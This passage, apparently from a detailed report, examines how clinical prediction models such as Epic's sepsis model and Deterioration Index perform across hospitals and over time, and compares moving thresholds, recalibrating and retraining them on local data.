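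A change in software can also make a model fail. One model predicted deaths in intensive care well until the hospital replaced its data management system with one that stored the same measurements slightly differently. The researchers fixed the problem by changing how they prepared the model's inputs. A hospital that assumed its patients had changed and retrained the model would have missed the cause.

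Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays that had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases with similar age, sex, body mass index and other patient details, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the cases on the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52. The model had learned which scanners and kinds of order went with fractures, but very little about bones. The ordinary test could not reveal this because its patients came from the same sites as the training patients.

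Flexible models may be more likely to learn such local patterns. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, a study of intensive care outcomes, models of low and medium complexity kept their accuracy across hospitals better than highly complex models did.

Habits also affect the outcome labels. When the US Medicare agency introduced new sepsis codes and payment groups, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately, while recorded mortality among sepsis patients fell. The change in coding is a more plausible explanation than a near-tripling of severe illness. A hospital that used those codes to check a model would have seen its sensitivity and PPV change because the labels had changed. Dutta and colleagues found that, even without a change in coding, the accuracy and lead time of their locally trained model varied substantially with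 the definition of sepsis they applied.

### How models age

All four kinds of shift can occur at a single hospital over time. Researchers developed several models to predict kidney injury using 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals and tracked their performance until 2012. AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk as kidney injury became less common and patients got older. The models ranged from logistic regression to neural networks, and the more advanced algorithms did not prevent this.

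EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, became less accurate in the same way. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted mortality was 5.6% in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, it predicted 7.6% and 2.8% died. Predicted mortality rose from about 1.4 times the true rate to 2.7 times, but AUROC showed no steady decline, so a hospital that checked only AUROC would have missed the problem. Van Calster and colleagues, who report both cases, conclude that calibration is usually more fragile than the ability to rank patients.

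A model's performance can also decline slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model from 2008–2010 on intensive care patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, of whom 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from 2008–2010. That loss matters, but a hospital might reasonably accept it while preparing a replacement.

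Those studies mostly applied models to stored records. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in routine use at one large healthcare organisation, which didn't change the models, their thresholds or their intended uses during the study. None of the four kept the performance it had shown in validation. Calibration often worsened before AUROC detectably changed. Missing and late data, both signs of changing workflow, were more strongly associated with the decline than changes in the patients were. Four anonymous systems at one organisation can't show how common this is, and an association doesn't prove that workflow was the cause. Still, performance declined even though the deployer kept to the specification. The study excluded systems whose thresholds changed or that staff frequently retrained, so it can't show whether those did better.

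### Covid-19 and the Michigan switch-off

The early pandemic produced a much faster shift. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts that version 1 would raise at a threshold of 6, with at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before their first Covid-19 case, the 24 hospitals averaged 10,159 patients a day, of whom 953 (9%) triggered an alert. Three weeks after it, the daily number of patients had fallen 35% to 6,634, but the daily number of alerts had risen 43% to 1,363, or 21% of patients.

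Part of the jump from 9% to 21% happened because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of their healthier patients. But having fewer healthy patients can't increase the number of alerts, so the extra 410 a day must have come from sicker patients or from signs of Covid-19 that resemble those of sepsis.

The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show whether the new alerts were wrong. The model computes its score from x alone, so alert counts can reveal a change in P(x) but not in P(y|x). Finlayson and colleagues go further and say that the pandemic "fundamentally altered the relationship between fevers and bacterial sepsis". This is medically plausible, since a virus was now causing many of the fevers, but their letter gives no measurements to support it. Wong, Cao and colleagues more cautiously suggest that even accurate alerts might have been unhelpful, because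 many hospitals respond to them on the assumption that the infection is bacterial.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after the University of Michigan's hospital admitted its first Covid-19 patient, nurses reported too many alerts from Epic's model, and the committee that governed the hospital's clinical AI switched the model off. This withdrawal overrode Epic's intended use in response to a disease that did not exist when Epic developed the model. The switch-off was temporary, since Wong and colleagues report that Michigan was using version 1 for live alerts before it adopted version 2.

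The committee had thin evidence, since it acted on staff complaints without a measured fall in accuracy. The decision was still sound, because nurses were losing time to alerts when they had little to spare, and the hospital could turn the model back on. Patients also had less to lose than one might expect, since the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases at Michigan even before the pandemic. A higher threshold would also have reduced the alerts, but if fever no longer indicated bacterial sepsis, the remaining alerts might have been no more reliable. Any harm from turning the alerts off is unknown, because neither paper measured what happened to patients with bacterial sepsis during that time.

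### How a model's own use distorts its evaluation

Using a model can also change the data a hospital later uses to evaluate it. Suppose a deterioration model flags 100 patients, of whom 27 would get worse without extra care, and misses 18 others who will. Its true PPV is 27% and its sensitivity is 60%. Staff respond to the flags and prevent 10 of the 27 deteriorations. The records now show 17 deteriorations among the flagged patients and 18 among the rest. An evaluation based on those records would give a PPV of 17% and a sensitivity of 49%. If staff had prevented all 27, both figures would be zero, even though the model would have helped more patients.

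Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, call these treatments "confounding medical interventions". They simulated clinicians acting on alerts from a published health record model. As the simulated treatments became more frequent and more effective, the observed AUROC fell, although the model's true accuracy did not change. In a second simulation, when the probability of treatment rose by 0.16, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the PPV by about 65%. Only the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, was unaffected. That result assumes that the model influences care solely through its alerts.

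They propose estimating how many bad outcomes the model's alerts prevented and adding them back into the calculation. In the example above, adding back the 10 prevented cases restores the PPV of 27%. In practice, that number has to be estimated, and the estimate is reliable only if no unmeasured factor influences both who gets treated and who gets worse, an assumption nobody can test from the data. The method also applies only to tools that make a single prediction per patient, whereas Epic's sepsis model updates its score every 15 minutes.

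For sepsis models, the bias can be in the opposite direction. As at the Houston hospitals, an alert may prompt the orders that make a patient count as septic. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results for version 2, but they note that sepsis rates did not change when version 2 arrived and that version 1 had already been sending alerts. This is good evidence that the switch itself had little effect on the labels, but weaker evidence that version 1's alerts had not already inflated the historical rates.

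A model can also look accurate because of the harm it causes. If doctors withhold intensive care from patients because a model predicts they will die, the patients may die as a result, and the prediction looks correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies which models can do harm while their measured performance holds steady, and finds that a fall in AUROC after deployment may be a sign that the model is helping.

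A hospital that abandons a tool because its performance figures have dropped may therefore be discarding one that works. Retraining the tool on the affected records can make it perform worse. In a simulation with data from 130,000 critical care admissions, a mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after retraining, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023). Silent trials and randomised trials such as MetroHealth's avoid the problem because they include patients whose care the alerts did not influence.

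### Why no validation is final

Because patients and measurements vary between places and over time, Van Calster and colleagues argue that a test on outside patients shows only how a model performs in one place at one time, so nobody should call a model "validated" as if that were permanent. Their best example is a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients with Covid-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled AUROC was 0.77, but the expected range at a new site was 0.63 to 0.87. Observed deaths at a new site could be anywhere from about a quarter of the predicted number to almost double it. A hospital can therefore infer very little from the average about how well the model will work there.

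Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, propose that each hospital test a model on its own patients before use and at regular intervals afterward. They doubt that broad validity is a sensible goal for models that read operational data. If a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask how that was possible. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, argue that insisting on overly broad generalisability can lead people to overlook systems that would be useful in particular settings.

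Outside tests are still useful. Van Calster and colleagues want more of them, and say that consistently good results from dozens of varied sites would be important and reassuring, though not a guarantee. Local testing can also be slow. They cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. At 2% prevalence, that means 5,000 to 10,000 patient encounters, which a small hospital could take a year or more to accumulate, and by then its patients or software may have changed.

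Following the developer's specification keeps the model and its stated use fixed, but it doesn't control which patients a hospital treats or how staff record their care, so it can't guarantee the developer's results. But a hospital's own version is just as exposed to changes in patients and record-keeping, and the evidence for it usually comes from one site and fewer patients. If a hospital overrides the specification because no model is ever truly validated, it has equally good reason to distrust the replacement.

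For a hospital too small to run a good test, the unmodified model has one advantage, which is that other hospitals' results with the same weights show at least the range of performance to expect. Once the hospital changes the weights, those results no longer describe its model, and it has to produce its own evidence.

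## Does adapting a model to local data make it safer?

A hospital whose patients differ from the developer's can move the model's alert threshold, recalibrate its scores to match the risks local patients face, or retrain it on the hospital's own records. A new threshold changes one number, recalibration usually changes two, and retraining can change every weight in the model. Changing more of the model can correct more kinds of error, but it requires more data and gives the hospital more ways to introduce new errors.

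### Moving the threshold

To choose a threshold, a hospital needs past scores and a record of which patients later developed the condition, but not access to the model's weights. Staff pick a goal, such as catching 60% of sepsis cases, and find the threshold that would have met it. Their choice doesn't change the model's AUROC.

A hospital can choose the wrong threshold if it tests on too few cases. Suppose it tests a threshold on 100 septic patients and catches 60. The true sensitivity could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. If it caught 600 of 1,000 septic patients, the range would narrow to 57% to 63%. A small hospital that moves its threshold after a few bad months may be reacting to chance.

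Borrowing a threshold avoids the need for local cases, but the threshold at which version 2 of Epic's sepsis model catches 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. If all four used 25, Epic's suggested starting threshold, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory and MetroHealth would catch more than 60% of cases, but with more false alerts than they would have if they caught only 60%. MetroHealth had about 102,000 encounters without sepsis in just over a year, so each extra percentage point of false alerts would mean about 1,000 more flagged patients. Michigan, which needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, would miss more than 40% of them. Staff at MetroHealth would soon notice the extra alerts, but nobody at Michigan would notice the missed cases without looking for them.

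All four systems had trained the model on their own records, so a score of 25 comes from a different model at each. A hospital that retrains its model but keeps the old threshold therefore has the same problem as one that borrows a threshold from elsewhere.

One threshold can work very differently for different patients, even within the same hospitals. Tuttle and colleagues applied a threshold of 25 to everyone at their three Boston-area hospitals. Among patients under 34, the model flagged only 35% of sepsis cases and fewer than 1% of patients without sepsis. Among those over 69, it flagged 67% of sepsis cases but also 32% of patients without sepsis. Flagged patients in the younger group were more likely to have sepsis than those in the older group (23% compared with 14%), which suggests that a lower threshold for younger patients might be worthwhile. But only 54 of the younger patients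 had sepsis, too few to set a separate threshold with any confidence.

### Recalibrating the risks

Recalibration corrects predicted risks that are too high or too low. The usual method works with the logit of a risk p, which is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The hospital replaces each predicted risk p with a corrected risk p′:

logit p′ = a + b × logit p

The hospital estimates a and b by fitting a logistic regression to its own records, with the logit of the model's prediction as the only input and the patient's actual outcome as the target.

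The intercept a raises or lowers all the predicted risks. In the earlier example, a model moves from a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis to one where 2% do. If septic patients look the same at both hospitals, the right correction is b = 1 and a = −1.3, which is the logit of 2% minus the logit of 7%. A predicted risk of 10% then becomes about 3%.

The slope b corrects predictions that are too extreme or too cautious. A model that has fitted its training data too closely tends to give risks too near 0% or 100%, and a slope below 1 makes them less extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, a prediction of 90% becomes 75% and a prediction of 10% becomes 25%. A slope above 1 spreads out predictions that are too cautious.

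As long as b is positive, the correction keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk. AUROC depends only on that order, so it doesn't change. If b is zero or negative, the model's ranking is useless or backwards at that hospital, and this kind of recalibration won't fix it.

Recalibration has limited value for a sepsis alert. If the hospital recalibrates the scores and moves the threshold to match, the same patients will trigger alerts as before. If it recalibrates but forgets to move the threshold, the number of alerts will change without anyone having decided that it should. Recalibration is most useful when a clinician reads the score as a risk or the hospital has a rule such as "review every patient whose risk is above 10%".

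Even after local training, Epic's score does not closely match a patient's actual risk of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues divided the scores from Mass General Brigham's localised model by 100 and compared them with observed rates of sepsis. The average error was about 5 percentage points, which is large given that only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. Even at very high thresholds, fewer than half of the flagged patients developed sepsis. They also found that acting on the scores would do more good than harm only if staff were willing to act at a low risk of sepsis, where a false alert does little harm compared with a missed case.

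Recalibration needs far fewer cases than retraining because it estimates only two numbers. But if a model overstates the risk for young patients and understates it for old ones, recalibration can correct the average and still leave the estimates for both groups wrong.

The result also depends on the outcome labels. Dutta and colleagues tested three definitions of sepsis on the same encounters, and the share that counted as septic ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. A model recalibrated to the broadest definition would predict, on average, 2.4 times the risk that it would if recalibrated to the narrowest.

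Recalibrating a model on patients it has already helped can be dangerous. The deterioration model described earlier flagged 100 patients, of whom 27 would have got worse without extra care but only 17 did. Recalibrating on their records would lower the average predicted risk for such patients from 27% to 17%. If the alert threshold stayed the same, some similar patients would no longer trigger an alert and would lose the care that had kept some of the earlier patients from getting worse.

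### Retraining on local records

Retraining is the only one of the three changes that can improve how the model ranks patients. If a high white cell count is a weaker sign of sepsis at one hospital than it was at the developer's sites, retraining can reduce its influence. Retraining also needs the most data. Mass General Brigham trained version 2 on about 250,000 encounters, which would include roughly 7,000 cases of sepsis at the rate Dutta and colleagues later observed. Its two critical access hospitals, a US category for small and mostly rural hospitals, had 102 cases between them in five and a half months. At that rate, the two hospitals would need more than 30 years to collect 7,000 cases.

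With few cases, the main danger is overfitting, where a model learns coincidences in its training data as if they were general patterns. If several of a small hospital's septic patients happened to take the same unusual medicine, a flexible model could treat the medicine as a sign of sepsis. The standard protection is to test the model on patients who were not in its training data, preferably from a later period. Dutta and colleagues trained their model on patients from early 2023 and tested it on patients from March to August 2024. Its accuracy did not measurably decline over those months.

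A test like that will not detect errors that the training and test records share. Epic's definition of sepsis for version 2 requires a clinician to have suspected an infection, which researchers infer from antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for microbes. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis therefore left out any septic patient who never received this treatment. Suppose doctors at one hospital often fail to recognise sepsis in confused elderly patients. The local training data would record these patients as not having sepsis, so the retrained model would learn to give them low scores. The test data would contain the same error, so those low scores would count as correct. The model would have learned to repeat the doctors' mistakes, and its AUROC could rise as a result. The global version has a similar weakness because Epic trained it on the same kind of records, but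 at least those records come from several health systems, so their errors may not match the local ones.

Preparing the data can introduce errors too. Before training, staff have to match each of the model's inputs to an item in the local record and decide what an empty entry means. Dutta and colleagues took a missing entry for oxygen delivery to mean that the patient was breathing room air. This is usually a fair assumption, but on a ward where nurses record oxygen late, the model would underestimate how sick some patients are.

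Repeated retraining adds another problem, because the model has influenced some of the records it is retrained on. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, a study of a model called Sepsis Watch, warns of such feedback loops because an alert can prompt staff to treat patients who never develop sepsis. It leaves how to account for them during retraining to future research. A hospital can avoid the problem the first time it retrains by using records from before the alerts began, but by the second time those records may be too old to use.

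### How version 2 performed after local training

Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 encounters at four health systems after the systems had trained version 2 on their own records and turned it on. To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
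| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every threshold. It also depended much less on what clinicians had already done. When the researchers counted scores only up to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03.

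Performance still varied between sites after local training, with AUROC ranging from 0.82 to 0.92. At every site, at least 74% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis. The burden of false alarms looks heavier when individual scores above the threshold are counted instead of patients, because staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 of these scores to find one case that began within the next 12 hours.

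Dutta and colleagues got a similar result in their silent trial of 198,494 encounters, with an AUROC of 0.89 and a PPV of 20% at 60% sensitivity. They defined sepsis by Sepsis-3, an international standard common in research, as they had when training the model. Under the CDC's surveillance definition, the AUROC was 0.85. Under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, it was 0.94, but PPV was lower than under Sepsis-3 because fewer patients met the criteria.

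The model also performed worse on the patients who matter most. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up 74% of the sepsis cases, the AUROC was only 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Of all the encounters, 68% were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. Almost none of those patients had sepsis, and a model can raise its overall AUROC a good deal by giving them low scores. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18, twice that for all patients, and it would still have flagged 36% of these admitted patients.

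Dutta and colleagues found that the model's AUROC under Sepsis-3 didn't fall when they counted only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. As at Michigan, some lactate orders may be routine, but the drop is large enough that a hospital shouldn't assume local training has removed the model's dependence on clinicians' suspicions.

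Tuttle and colleagues tested the global version, also in a silent trial, and found an AUROC of 0.86 per patient, which is better than two of the four localised models in the table. The hour-by-hour figure was only 0.62. Dutta and colleagues reported 0.84 for individual predictions by their localised model over the same eight-hour horizon, but local training may not explain the difference.

Differences in method could explain much of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients who had been in hospital for the same number of hours, left out the first two hours, and averaged the results. That is a harder test than pooling scores from different points in the stay. Sepsis and high scores are both more common soon after arrival, so a model looks more accurate in a pooled analysis simply because it gives new arrivals higher scores. The two studies also measured organ dysfunction differently,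 and Tuttle and colleagues say their results are not directly comparable with those of the localised model.

They expect that the model would do better if their health system "recalibrated" it to local data. Recalibration in the strict sense would not change either of their AUROCs. Only a change to the model's weights could raise them, and none of these three studies ran the global and localised versions on the same patients. Wong and colleagues say they cannot comment on the model without local training, because all their sites had trained it locally.

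### First-hour scores and muted alerts

Epic instructs users to disregard version 2's first-hour scores when no blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time. The excluded patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% in Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan.

The 60% sensitivity in the table applies only to the remaining patients. If we count the excluded patients as missed, as they would be in practice, sensitivity falls to 54% at Emory, 51% in Oregon, 48% at MetroHealth and 42% at Michigan. The instruction is sensible because an unreliable score can mislead staff, but a hospital that looks only at the 60% figure will overestimate how many septic patients the system detects.

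A hospital could override the instruction and show the early scores. Some of these patients are already very ill, so even a rough signal might help. But the study by Wong and colleagues doesn't show whether it would, because they discarded those scores before measuring accuracy. A better first step is to get blood counts back sooner. Wong and colleagues note that hospitals differ in how consistently they can draw and process a blood count within an hour, so part of the gap comes from workflow, which a hospital can improve without departing from the specification. Until then, the hospital needs another way to screen patients for sepsis in their first hour.

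Muting causes a similar loss for a different reason. Wong and colleagues found that muting alerts for eight hours after each one would greatly reduce their number but would not make the remaining ones more accurate. In the simulation by Tuttle and colleagues, the same mute lowered the hour-by-hour AUROC to 0.53.

The timing of the alerts fits their explanation that an early false alert can suppress a later true one. In the first two hours after admission, 13.6% of predictions reached the threshold, compared with 1.7% to 2.9% later. Of the sepsis cases, 72% began within the first 12 hours. If an alert sounds one hour after admission and staff dismiss it as false, the patient has no further alerts until hour nine, and by then many sepsis cases have already begun.

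Muting an alert is less dangerous if a clinician examines the patient first and keeps watching them afterwards than if the software mutes automatically or staff dismiss alerts without looking. A hospital could let a new alert through when the score rises well above the level that staff dismissed. That might preserve most of the reduction in alerts without hiding a patient who is getting worse, but neither study tested it. For now, a hospital that mutes alerts should measure how many septic patients the muted system still catches, because tests of the unmuted model don't measure this.

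### Adapted and unadapted models at the same site

A fair test of local training would run the original and adapted models on the same patients. The closest available comparison for Epic's model is between versions 1 and 2. Dutta and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Currey and Tarabichi at a safety-net hospital's emergency department, in which version 2 had an AUROC of 0.90 and version 1 had 0.77. Wong and colleagues also ran both versions on the same patients. But besides allowing local training in version 2, Epic changed the type of model and the outcome it was trained on, so these results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the local data.

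Yang, Soltan and Clifton (2022), in *Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings*, made a more direct comparison. They used vital signs and blood tests from four National Health Service (NHS) hospital trusts in England to predict which emergency patients had Covid-19. They built a small neural network at each trust and tested it at the other three in three ways: unchanged, with its threshold moved to catch 85% of cases in local data, and fine-tuned, which means trained further on local patients. For comparison, they also built a model from scratch at each trust. At any given trust, they tested every approach on the same patients.

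The figures for imported models below are averages over the networks from the other trusts.

| | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, imported and unchanged | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| AUROC, imported and fine-tuned | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.925 |
| AUROC, built locally | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.902 |
| Sensitivity, imported and unchanged | 76% | 67% | 71% | 86% |
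| Sensitivity, new threshold | 80% | 79% | 88% | 86% |
| Sensitivity, fine-tuned | 81% | 80% | 86% | 86% |

Adaptation helped, but most of the gain in sensitivity came from the simplest change, a new threshold, which raised sensitivity by 12 percentage points at Portsmouth and 17 at Birmingham. Fine-tuning then made little further difference to sensitivity but improved AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02, which should mean somewhat fewer false alerts for the same number of detected cases. A new threshold alone catches more cases by flagging more patients, so it also produces more false alerts.

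Even a threshold set on local data can miss its target. At Oxford and Portsmouth, sensitivity was about 80%, below the target of 85%. Oxford had set its threshold using patients from before the pandemic and from the first wave, then tested it on patients from the second wave, so its patients had probably changed between the two periods.

The smallest trust, Bedfordshire, is the most relevant to a hospital with little data. It had only 85 Covid-19 cases for training, and its own model had a slightly lower AUROC than models imported unchanged from other trusts. The test group had only 29 cases, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that building its own model helped the trust. Bedfordshire's models also did worse than average at the other trusts, even after fine-tuning.

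Yang and colleagues describe another danger of fine-tuning, called catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from the original patients as it adjusts to new ones. They reduced the risk by letting each round of training change the weights only slightly. A hospital might not notice the loss at first, because the model has just been trained on patients like its current ones, but the loss would matter if the mix of patients later shifted back toward the original one.

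The exact gains may not apply to Epic's model. Sepsis, unlike Covid-19, has no laboratory test that settles who has it. Yang and colleagues also scaled the inputs using each trust's own averages, so even the "unchanged" models had some local adjustment. And version 2 is made of decision trees, which, according to Yang and colleagues, hospitals can't usually fine-tune in the same way because that kind of model needs all its training data at once. Its local training is probably closer to building a model locally from the developer's design. In the English study, building models this way raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03 at the three larger trusts compared with the unchanged imports.

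These gains are modest, but a large health system could well decide they are worth the work. A small hospital would gain less and risk more. Yang and colleagues suggest starting with the model as supplied and adapting it as local cases accumulate. That order seems sensible, provided the hospital checks the threshold before staff rely on the alerts.

### Sepsis Watch in Ohio

Some models seem to perform well at new sites without much adaptation. Duke Health in North Carolina developed Sepsis Watch for its own emergency departments. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four sites of Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960. The lowest figure was about as good as what the localised version 2 achieved at Emory.

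Valan and colleagues call this a reproducibility study and, in their abstract, credit the model with "portability". The abstract doesn't mention retraining, so Duke's weights were probably used in Ohio unchanged. Even so, someone would have had to do the local work of matching Summa's records to the model's inputs.

The result weakens the argument that a sepsis model has to learn from each hospital's own patients. Epic's version 1 also used the same weights everywhere and often did badly, so fixed weights alone don't explain its failures. Its inputs and its definition of sepsis are at least as likely to be the cause, and retraining a model with the same faults on local data could easily preserve them.

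Sepsis Watch had an easier task than version 2 did in the studies above, because all the Ohio patients were in emergency departments. Dutta and colleagues found that their localised model was most accurate there, with an AUROC of 0.90 for individual predictions, compared with 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Sepsis Watch also had a problem with false alerts. The area under its precision-recall curve, roughly its average PPV across all levels of sensitivity, was 0.18 to 0.25, compared with 0.24 for the localised version 2 at Mass General Brigham. The Ohio study tested the model's predictions, but not whether patients did better.

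A hospital with a few dozen sepsis cases a year has too little data to retrain a model reliably or to measure precisely whether retraining helped. It may be safer using a model that has worked unchanged at several similar hospitals and checking the model's threshold against as many local cases as it can collect.

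## What happened when hospitals gave a deterioration score new patients or a new role?

Hospitals have applied the Epic Deterioration Index to new groups of patients and attached new decisions to its score.

The index, which scores each patient from 0 to 100, predicts any of four events in the next 12 to 38 hours: a call to a rapid response team (critical care staff who come to a ward patient's bedside), resuscitation, intensive care or death. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) reports that Epic developed the index on data from three healthcare organisations between 2012 and 2016. The paper lists its inputs as age, vital signs, nurses' assessments of consciousness, heart rhythm and oxygen needs, and blood results such as potassium and white cell count. According to Houston Methodist's *Epic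 Deterioration Index Physician Tip Sheet* (2021), the index uses 16 variables, whereas the Stanford researchers counted 31. The hospitals may have counted differently or run different versions, and outsiders can't easily check because Epic has not published the model's parameters.

The index uses only the latest value of each input, so one new reading can change the score substantially. Singh and colleagues saw large swings between 15-minute updates. They advise hospitals to check whether a patient has ever crossed a threshold rather than rely on any single score.

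### Uses that Epic encouraged

In a May 2020 post, Epic (2020) presented the index as a way for clinicians to "intervene faster when a patient's condition is likely to worsen". This is an early-warning role, in which a high score brings a patient extra attention. Epic also promoted the index for Covid-19, reporting that 21 organisations were using it for more than 16,000 Covid-19 patients and that Epic had released an update to help them measure how well the index worked. Using the index on these patients was therefore not an override, even though the model's training data predated the disease.

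Epic also reported, with evident approval, that clinicians used the score to help decide which patients to transfer to a hospital with open intensive care beds. It has publicised hospitals that built their own response around the index. Epic's *Saving Lives with AI* (2022) credits one Novant Health hospital's use of the index with a 22% fall in mortality. Customers get more detail than the public. Epic's *Predictive DSI* (2025) says Epic gives them guidance on configuring each model for its intended use and tools for testing it on their own data.

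Other uses go beyond Epic's public description. In a study described earlier, researchers tried using the score to predict death among cancer patients who were already in intensive care. Another such use is moving patients to less intensive care because of a low score, since a warning tool is for finding patients who need more care. Refusing someone an intensive care bed because of a low score would be even further from Epic's description.

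### Covid-19 patients

Hospitals began using the index on Covid-19 patients before anyone had published a peer-reviewed validation of it in any group of patients. Singh and colleagues note that health systems used it in conflicting ways and with very different thresholds.

The figures in Epic's post were not enough to show whether the index worked. In over 40% of the cases where a patient at Parkview Health needed a ventilator, the score had indicated high risk more than three hours earlier, so it may have given no such warning in more than half. Parkview also found that 75% of patients with a score in the middle zone eventually went to intensive care, a high rate for a zone that staff might read as moderate risk. The post doesn't include the number of high scores that were false alarms.

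Singh and colleagues studied 392 Covid-19 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between March and May 2020, leaving out patients who went straight to intensive care. The hospital had been calculating the index since late 2018 without showing it to clinicians, so the scores could not have influenced treatment. In 103 of the hospitalisations (26%), the patient needed intensive care or a ventilator, or died.

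The AUROC was 0.79, the same as the pooled figure in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and close to Epic's own 0.80, so the index ranked patients with the new disease about as well as it ranked others. But no threshold gave both a high PPV and a high sensitivity. At a threshold of 68.8, the index flagged 14% of the hospitalisations, and 74% of those ended in one of the bad outcomes, with a median warning of 24 hours. Sensitivity was only 39%, so about 63 of the 103 patients who deteriorated never reached the threshold beforehand. The researchers chose 68.8 after seeing how each threshold performed on these same patients, which tends to overstate how well a threshold would perform elsewhere.

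The high PPV depended on how common deterioration was. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, another Michigan comparison, reported deterioration in 20.6% of Covid-19 encounters and 4.2% of others. The figures from Singh and colleagues imply a specificity of about 95%. If sensitivity and specificity stayed the same on an ordinary ward where 4.2% of patients deteriorate, the PPV at the 68.8 threshold would fall from 74% to about 26%. A hospital that set its threshold during the pandemic would have had good reason to recheck it afterwards.

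Singh and colleagues also tested whether the index could identify patients who could safely move to a less intensive setting, such as a field hospital. Among 286 patients who were still in hospital after 48 hours and had not yet deteriorated, the AUROC fell to 0.65. Of the patients whose score had never exceeded 37.9, 10% later deteriorated, compared with 19% of all 286. Low-scoring patients therefore had roughly half the overall risk, but that may still be too high for patients about to lose close monitoring. The low-scoring group was also small, and the paper reports its size inconsistently, as both 14 patients and 13% of the 286. The researchers concluded that the index might help with such decisions but that staff should not rely on the score alone.

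### Simpler scores

Hospitals can use an early warning score without a proprietary model. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a public checklist that gives points for abnormal vital signs, and a nurse can add them up without a computer. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared NEWS with five other scores, using 362,926 encounters from 2019 to 2023 at seven hospitals in the Yale New Haven system. In 4.6% of these encounters, the patient moved from a ward to intensive care or died on a ward.

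NEWS2 (an updated NEWS) and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) are also public checklists. The other three scores are proprietary: the Epic index, the Rothman Index and eCART, a machine learning model. The AUROCs below are for predicting one of these events within 24 hours. For the other columns, the researchers set each score's threshold to match the 98.5% specificity of a NEWS score of 7.

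| | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV | Median warning, in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 43% | 23% | 11 |
| NEWS2 | 0.831 | 31% | 16% | 6 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 32% | 19% | 8 |
| Rothman Index | 0.828 | 28% | 17% | 0 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 24% | 15% | 1 |
| MEWS | 0.757 | 28% | 17% | 5 |

NEWS had a higher AUROC than the Epic index at all seven hospitals. MEWS ranked patients worse than the Epic index overall, but at this high threshold it caught slightly more cases and had a higher PPV. At a lower threshold, where the scores had similar sensitivity, the Epic index flagged 6,170 more patients than NEWS over their whole stay but caught 370 fewer of those who deteriorated.

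The gap is less clear in the patient counts at the high threshold. About 24% of the patients flagged by the Epic index deteriorated at some point, compared with 22% of those flagged by NEWS. But the index missed 46% of the patients who deteriorated, while NEWS missed 33%. The missed cases partly explain the short median warning time, because the researchers counted each one as zero hours.

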